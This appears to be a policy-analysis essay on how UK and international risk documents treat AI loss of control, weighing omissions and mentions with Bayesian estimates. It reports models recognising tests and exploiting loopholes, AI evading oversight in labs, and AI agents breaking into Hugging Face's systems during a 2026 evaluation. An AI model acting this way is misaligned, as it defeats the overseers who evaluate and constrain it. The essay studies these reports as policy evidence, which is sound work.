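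Readers cannot turn this statement into a number, and the same is true of the IPCC's 2021 sentence on the Atlantic circulation. It is still more useful than silence, because nobody can cite the report as showing that experts dismiss the risk or that they agree it is likely.

The International AI Safety Report was out of date almost at once. It covered research up to early December 2024, and OpenAI announced a much stronger reasoning model later that month. Bengio added a note about the model to the finished report. In October 2025 the team published the first of two interim updates, because a yearly report had turned out to be too slow.

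In the second edition, published in February 2026, the experts still disagreed about how likely loss of control is, and still thought that current systems lacked the abilities it would require. But they reported early signs of some of those abilities. For example, models had become more likely to detect that they were being tested, which makes it harder to predict from tests how they will behave in use.

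### British documents since 2025

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 gives AI four pages. The definition mentions technical advances "outpacing safety measures", and the entry covers biased data, disinformation, fraud, images of child abuse, lost jobs, falling tax revenue and energy use. The longer-term uncertainties include unemployment and an arms race between countries. A diagram of connected risks includes AI that helps someone design a biological weapon, but the entry does not mention loss of control.

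This omission is harder to explain than the one in Annex B. The analysis was for medium- and long-term risks, so its time horizon did not exclude an existential threat from AI. Officials had not overlooked the possibility either, because the Government Office for Science helped to produce the analysis and had also written Annex A, where it could not rule out such a threat. The entry cites Annex A in a footnote, but only as evidence that AI can generate content, pass exams and make images from text.

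They gave no reason. They may have wanted to describe only harms for which they could cite current evidence, since each chapter has a section headed "current evidence". They may also have thought another department was dealing with the subject.

In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, said in his annual public speech that the service had to think about autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight and control. He stressed that he was not forecasting a Hollywood film. The speech came within about three months of a chronic risk analysis that left this danger out.

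On 25 February 2026, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered a question from Iqbal Mohamed about the next National Risk Register (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Jarvis did not say whether the register would include loss-of-control scenarios. He said that the 2025 edition mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that the AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology "includes AI-loss-of control scenarios".

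In 2023 the government promised a central team to identify and monitor AI risks, and in February 2024 it said it would consult on a risk register covering the whole economy. It has not published the register, so outsiders do not know how many loss-of-control scenarios it contains, what happens in them or what likelihood officials gave them.

Jarvis's answer shows that officials have considered loss of control and written it down. It is much weaker evidence that they think the danger serious, because the minister described the register as covering the full spectrum of AI risks, and such a list will include many minor ones. Suppose the register would include loss of control 95% of the time if officials had good reason to think it serious and 70% of the time if they did not. Learning that it is listed would then raise a 10% probability that they have good reason to only about 13%.

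The government published the new National Risk Register five months later. The title of the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) shows what ministers wanted people to notice. In the accompanying guide, the government links three of the seven new entries to the heading "technology and AI". In those entries, AI makes existing threats worse but is not their cause. It can automate cyber-attacks, speed them up and put them within reach of less skilled attackers.

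The 2023 list contained no AI scenario, none of the seven entries added in 2026 is one, and the guide classifies AI itself as a chronic risk. When asked directly, Jarvis did not point to an AI scenario in the 2025 edition. The register's 95 entries therefore very likely include no acute AI scenario. The classified assessment may differ, since officials acknowledge that they do not publish some highly sensitive areas.

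The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report issued on the same day, describes large and overlapping risks from AI to "economy, jobs, and social trust". Its examples are cyber-attacks on supply chains and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people. An official who knew what the unpublished AI register contains could have written this passage without saying anything false.

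### Autumn 2026

On 12 October 2026 the government changed its public description of the risk. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) named "AI loss of control risk", which it described as autonomous systems evading human oversight. Ministers said they would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services against this risk, and would look at ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses.

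The Cabinet Office was also working with the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It warned that a major incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. This describes an acute risk, but the register of acute risks that the department had published three months earlier apparently had no entry for it.

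The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers to listen when their own scientists warn of serious dangers, and not to release a system whose risks they cannot adequately control. The announcement is a plan to examine measures, not a risk assessment, so it has no likelihood or impact score. But ministers seldom plan responses to incidents they think cannot happen.

In November the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) urged the government to "stop being squeamish" about telling the public what threats the country faces. Its summary quotes MI5's director as saying that AI is "supercharging" risks ranging from cyber-attacks to biological weapons, which is the narrower concern about people misusing AI.

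On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, according to the Prime Minister's Office. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement, the Manchester Compact, on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Business Quarter reported that he wants international principles to come before a British law on AI, which a parliamentary committee recommended in September.

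American statements also changed, though less steadily. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In November he told Reuters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, and Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

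A president's remarks are poor evidence for or against the danger. No analysis published in September showed the fears to be groundless, and none published in October showed them to be justified. The choice of Clayton may matter more, because his office also produces the Annual Threat Assessment. If the next edition discusses loss of control, readers will be able to see the agencies' reasoning.

### What drove the entries

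Mentions of loss of control in the public record do not appear to have become steadily more common as AI improved, as would be expected if British officials had simply grown more worried.

| Date | British document or statement | Purpose | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | National Risk Register | Emergency planning | Absent |
| October 2023 | Annex A | Long-range background for a summit | Existential threat not ruled out |
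| October 2023 | Annex B | Threats up to 2025 | Absent |
| July 2025 | *Chronic Risks Analysis* | Slow-moving national risks | Absent |
| February 2026 | Jarvis's answer | Reply to an MP | Disclosed as part of an unpublished register |
| July 2026 | Guide to the new register | Emergency planning | Absent |
| October 2026 | Announcement on AI defences | New policy | Named as a risk |

A document's purpose is a better predictor than its date of whether it mentions AI catastrophe. The only clear exception is the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which omits AI catastrophe although its purpose would have allowed a mention.

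New capabilities clearly also mattered. The European case is the best evidence, because the Commission's 2021 draft and the 2024 Act had the same subject and legal basis. ChatGPT appeared in between, and lawmakers added rules for the kind of model behind it. In October 2026 the British government likewise said it was acting because AI systems were becoming more powerful and autonomous.

The effect of expert warnings on these documents is hard to separate from the effect of AI capabilities, since the experts were reacting to the same models. But many of the experts had been worried for years, and governments gave them little attention until 2023. The warnings probably affected the documents' wording and timing more than the underlying concern. The effect of summits is clearer, because some documents would not exist without them. Officials published the two annexes to prepare for the Bletchley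 summit, which also led to the international report.

Critics have argued since 2023 that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract regulators from present harms, or to win rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Annex A expresses some of this suspicion. But when European lawmakers were about to impose binding rules, the companies mostly asked for weaker ones. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed mandatory rules for general-purpose models, after lobbying by firms including the French developer Mistral. Campaign groups worried about catastrophic risk lobbied for the rules. Corporate self-interest therefore does not explain why loss of control was included in European law, though it may help to explain why parts of the regime are voluntary.

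Public anxiety may also influence officials. The United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries for its 2026 Global Risk Report and found that concern about AI and other frontier technologies had risen sharply, including the fear that they would concentrate power. Concern about new pandemics fell more than concern about any other risk. Pandemics had not become much less likely in the six years since Covid-19, so at least some of the change in concern reflected news coverage, and the rise in concern about AI may have too.

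The documents are also connected. European lawmakers borrowed the Bletchley wording. Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction, chaired the international report and led one of the groups that drafted the European code. Suppose each of four documents is twice as likely to list loss of control if the danger is serious as if it is not. If the four were independent, together they would raise a 10% belief that the danger is serious to 64%. If three merely copied the first, that belief should rise only to about 18%. The right figure is somewhere between, because the code and the international report were each based on a fresh examination of the research, but both drew on many of the same studies and consulted many of the same people.

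## Whether a missing AI scenario counts against the risk

The 2026 National Risk Register very likely has no entry for a sudden emergency in which people lose control of AI. Suppose a reader thought there was a 10% chance that loss of control is a serious risk to Britain before noticing this omission. The reader can update that 10% using the likelihood ratio of an omission, (1 − s·d·r) / (1 − s·g), after choosing a value for each input. Nobody has measured the inputs, but official documents give some grounds for a low and a high estimate of each.

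### Estimating the inputs

Scope is the hardest to judge. Officials class AI as a chronic risk, which keeps it off the register unless a department proposes a discrete event. Such an event is not hard to describe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes "bounded" loss of control, which people could contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible. A bounded incident resembles the emergencies planners already prepare for, but no stockpile or response team would help after a strict one. Novelty alone does not exclude a danger, since officials listed disease X, a pathogen nobody has identified. A fair range for s is 0.1 to 0.5.

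Detection looks better, because the science department's unpublished AI register includes loss-of-control scenarios and the government has spent money on the subject. It commissioned RAND to study how to prepare for loss-of-control incidents, according to a House of Lords Library briefing, and a minister described a consortium distributing up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human goals, in a written answer published by Parallel Parliament. But officials can know about a danger and still underrate it, as IMF staff did with subprime lending, so d could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9.

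The subject is not secret, since the head of MI5 raised it in a public speech. Yet officials put their scenarios in a document they have not published. They may have thought that one register was enough, or that the details were sensitive. I would put r between 0.3 and 0.8. For g, the chance that officials list a danger that is not serious, I would keep the earlier value of 0.1.

The same exercise gives lower numbers for the December 2020 register. *Half of the National Risk Register is Missing*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes that edition as a catalogue of risks over the next two years, and few people in 2020 expected AI to escape control by 2022. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asked the government to look well beyond two years so that the classified assessment could capture extreme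 risks. The 2020 register did include chronic risks, and AI could have been listed among them, so s was perhaps 0.02 to 0.1.

Detection was also doubtful. CSER's *Risk management in the UK* rated British practice as good by international standards, but warned that the NSRA's flaws were serious enough that major risks might be going unidentified. The centre's researchers study extreme risks and may be quick to see them as neglected, but the omission of a coronavirus pandemic supports their warning. The public list then had only 38 entries, so g was lower too.

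| Input | 2026, low | 2026, high | 2020, low | 2020, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope (s) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Detected if serious (d) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Published if detected (r) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Listed if not serious (g) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| A 10% belief becomes | 9.9% | 7.0% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

With the most generous values, the 2026 omission lowers the reader's belief by less than a third. Scope matters most, since cutting s alone from 0.5 to 0.1 in the generous 2026 column raises the result from 7.0% to 9.4%. Cutting r alone to its low value raises it to 9.2%, and cutting d alone raises it to 8.2%. The Cabinet Office could settle much of this by stating whether a bounded AI incident was eligible for the register.

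### Silence before 2023

The register's earlier omission of AI is also poor evidence that nobody in government was paying attention. If AI had a 5% chance of being in scope, officials who were fully alert to the danger, with d at 0.9 and r at 0.6, would still have left it out 97% of the time. A reader who thought official inattention 50% likely beforehand should therefore have moved only to about 51%.

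Other documents show more about how much attention the government gave AI risk. In 2016 it could not summarise the evidence behind its AI policy, and in 2021 it was still only promising to study catastrophic risks. It seems to have given AI risk little attention, but the assessment's two-year horizon would have kept AI off the list anyway.

### The case for trusting official caution

The better argument for reassurance rests on what governments know and what their experts have concluded. Ministers can see intelligence that the public cannot. In October 2025 the head of MI5 said that his service, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute should be thinking deeply about AI that evades control, and added, "We're on the case." Panels from industry, charities and universities review risks for the register, partly to avoid groupthink. If these people had found strong signs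 of an approaching catastrophe, we would expect emergency laws or a surge in spending, and until autumn 2026 there was little of either.

Bodies that examined the question also tended to be sceptical. The White House in 2016 thought general AI very unlikely within 20 years, and many of the experts British officials consulted in 2023 thought an existential threat highly unlikely. Some researchers went further. The House of Lords Library cites a 2023 article in *The Economist* by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and others, whose headline called the fears overdone.

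This is a good argument against the idea that governments are sitting on proof of imminent disaster. It is a much weaker argument against the claim that the risk is serious, because an unlikely catastrophe can still be a serious risk. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should be enough to make the subject a security priority. An official who put the chance at 5% could truthfully call the event unlikely.

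Governments also have less of an advantage in assessing AI than in assessing terrorism. Spies can learn an enemy's plans, but most of the evidence about an unreleased AI model is inside the company that built it. In their 2023 paper on future risks, British officials wrote that monitoring would remain difficult without access to models during development. The AI Security Institute has since gained some access, but officials who depend on developers for evidence are in a similar position to the IMF when it relied on American regulators for its view of American banks.

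### Whether anyone can put a number on it

In 2024 two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued in the AI as Normal Technology essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI extinction. In their view, a forecaster has only personal judgement to offer a sceptic in support of such a number. An insurer can point to thousands of past car accidents, but there are no past AI takeovers, and no theory of how AI progress leads to catastrophe compares with the physics of asteroid impacts.

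Estimates of the risk differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, AI experts gave a median 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. Skilled general forecasters gave a median of 0.38%. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds.

A forecaster's good track record is also weak evidence that their estimates of rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. Someone who is excellent at forecasting elections could therefore overstate the probability of rare disasters ten-thousandfold without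 anybody noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk tend to be too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting.

More recent estimates are also easy to misread. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave each of 18 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm over five years, assuming business as usual. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%, but they are surely not independent. The study's examples of catastrophe include a million deaths, but also a loss of $100 billion, roughly the damage from one of the worst hurricanes, so a reader who saw only "10%" could easily have the wrong event in mind.

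Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that words are worse than numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call some policies helpful "even if the risk is negligible", and readers will disagree about what "negligible" means. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of AI extinction at one in a million and the chance of a cyber-attack that blacks out the American grid at 1%. Hickman suggests that the sceptic might raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. That is a mistake, because the two original estimates allow a rise to at most one in 10,000. Readers could not have caught it if Hickman had written only that the sceptic would be "much more worried", which seems to support the case for numbers.

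Hickman also points to Metaculus forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% two weeks before the invasion, while commentators contradicted one another. This comparison is weaker because the question was settled within months and the forecasters had troop movements to watch.

Another reply, in a comment under the essay, was that if the forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, yet Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They answer in part that whoever wants to limit people's freedom has to justify it. That is a reasonable rule for making laws, but it gives a reader no reason to think the danger is large or small. The host of the Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian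 reasoning. This seems unfair, since they accept that unique events can have probabilities and object only that these particular estimates have so little basis.

I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the published probability estimates deserve little trust. But that makes AI's absence from the register less informative. An acute entry needs a likelihood score, so officials who thought nobody could estimate the likelihood would leave AI out whether or not it was dangerous. A sceptic therefore can't argue both that the probability is unknowable and that the omission shows officials found it to be low. Officials don't apply this standard consistently, though, since they score a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, which also has no real precedent.

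### Inclusion as evidence

Even if silence is weak evidence against the risk, a mention isn't necessarily strong evidence for it. In the earlier example, a listing raised a 10% belief to 44%, but only because g was as low as 0.1. There are reasons to think g has been much higher for AI since 2023.

The best-known reason is money. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said this network steered lawmakers away from present harms such as bias and towards far-off catastrophes and licensing rules that would suit the leading companies. Companies had their own motive. British officials noted that year that developers need people to believe their models are powerful in order to attract investment. In Britain, the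 House of Lords Library reports that over 100 parliamentarians support ControlAI, a group that wants a ban on superintelligence.

The usual answer is correct that an argument can be sound whoever paid to spread it. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener also raised the worry in the early decades of computing, long before this money was spent, and companies have spent heavily to weaken AI rules, so lobbying pushes in both directions. These points defend the argument about AI, but not the value of an official mention as evidence. If advisers and executives brought up extinction so often that officials would have mentioned it half the time even without good grounds, then g is 0.5 and the mention raises a 10% belief only to about 14%.

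Scope and politics weaken the evidence from a scenario's inclusion, just as they weaken the evidence from its omission. The science department's register would include almost any AI danger, however minor. The Bletchley Declaration mentioned catastrophe partly because Rishi Sunak wanted a summit about safety, and the Paris statement largely left it out because the French hosts wanted one about opportunity. If the hosts' aims are a reason to give the Paris omission less weight, they are also a reason to give the Bletchley mention less weight.

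### A stated judgement on present systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) is better evidence than any of these lists, because its experts examined loss of control directly. They judged that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks", and they gave reasons that others can check. AI agents failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. Models could not reliably complete steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing the identity checks for renting computing power. AI systems had evaded oversight in laboratories, but mostly in crude ways that researchers detected.

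Suppose experts this thorough would have reached that verdict 10% of the time if current systems could permanently escape control, and 95% of the time if they could not. The verdict would then lower an estimate of that possibility from 10% to about 1.2%. Even if each register that omits the scenario counted equally against the same narrow claim, the same reduction would take nearly 280 independent registers at the low values for 2026, or six at the high values.

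Repetitions of the verdict in other publications add little evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control, but it cites the International AI Safety Report for this claim. The House of Lords Library also repeated the claim, relying on earlier editions of the report.

The experts' verdict covers only cases in which AI systems actively undermine control and regaining it would be impossible or extremely costly. They set aside the slower possibility that people hand over so many decisions that oversight becomes a formality. They also said there wasn't enough evidence to determine how today's abilities would develop into future risk. The blogger titotal makes the same point about data in general in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend line of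 deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to the technology that produced the data.

What counts as "current" also changes quickly. When the experts wrote, the length of task that agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would be about 2.7 times as long after ten months.

Then, in summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A UN panel of 40 experts examined the breach in a brief and found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together outside a laboratory (summarised in Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

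People stopped the agents, so the incident doesn't refute the February verdict about irreversible loss of control. But the UN panel defined loss of control more broadly, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, and it found that halting this incident did not ensure that people could control more capable systems. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat uncertainty about one as evidence that AI would stay controllable. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and also chaired the International AI Safety Report, so the two assessments are not fully independent, though the incident itself is new evidence.

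Later verdicts may also be harder to trust. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly recognise tests and find loopholes in them, so dangerous abilities could go undetected until a model is in use. If the chance that experts would wrongly clear a dangerous system rose from 10% to 40%, the same reassuring sentence would lower a 10% belief that the system is dangerous only to about 4.5%.
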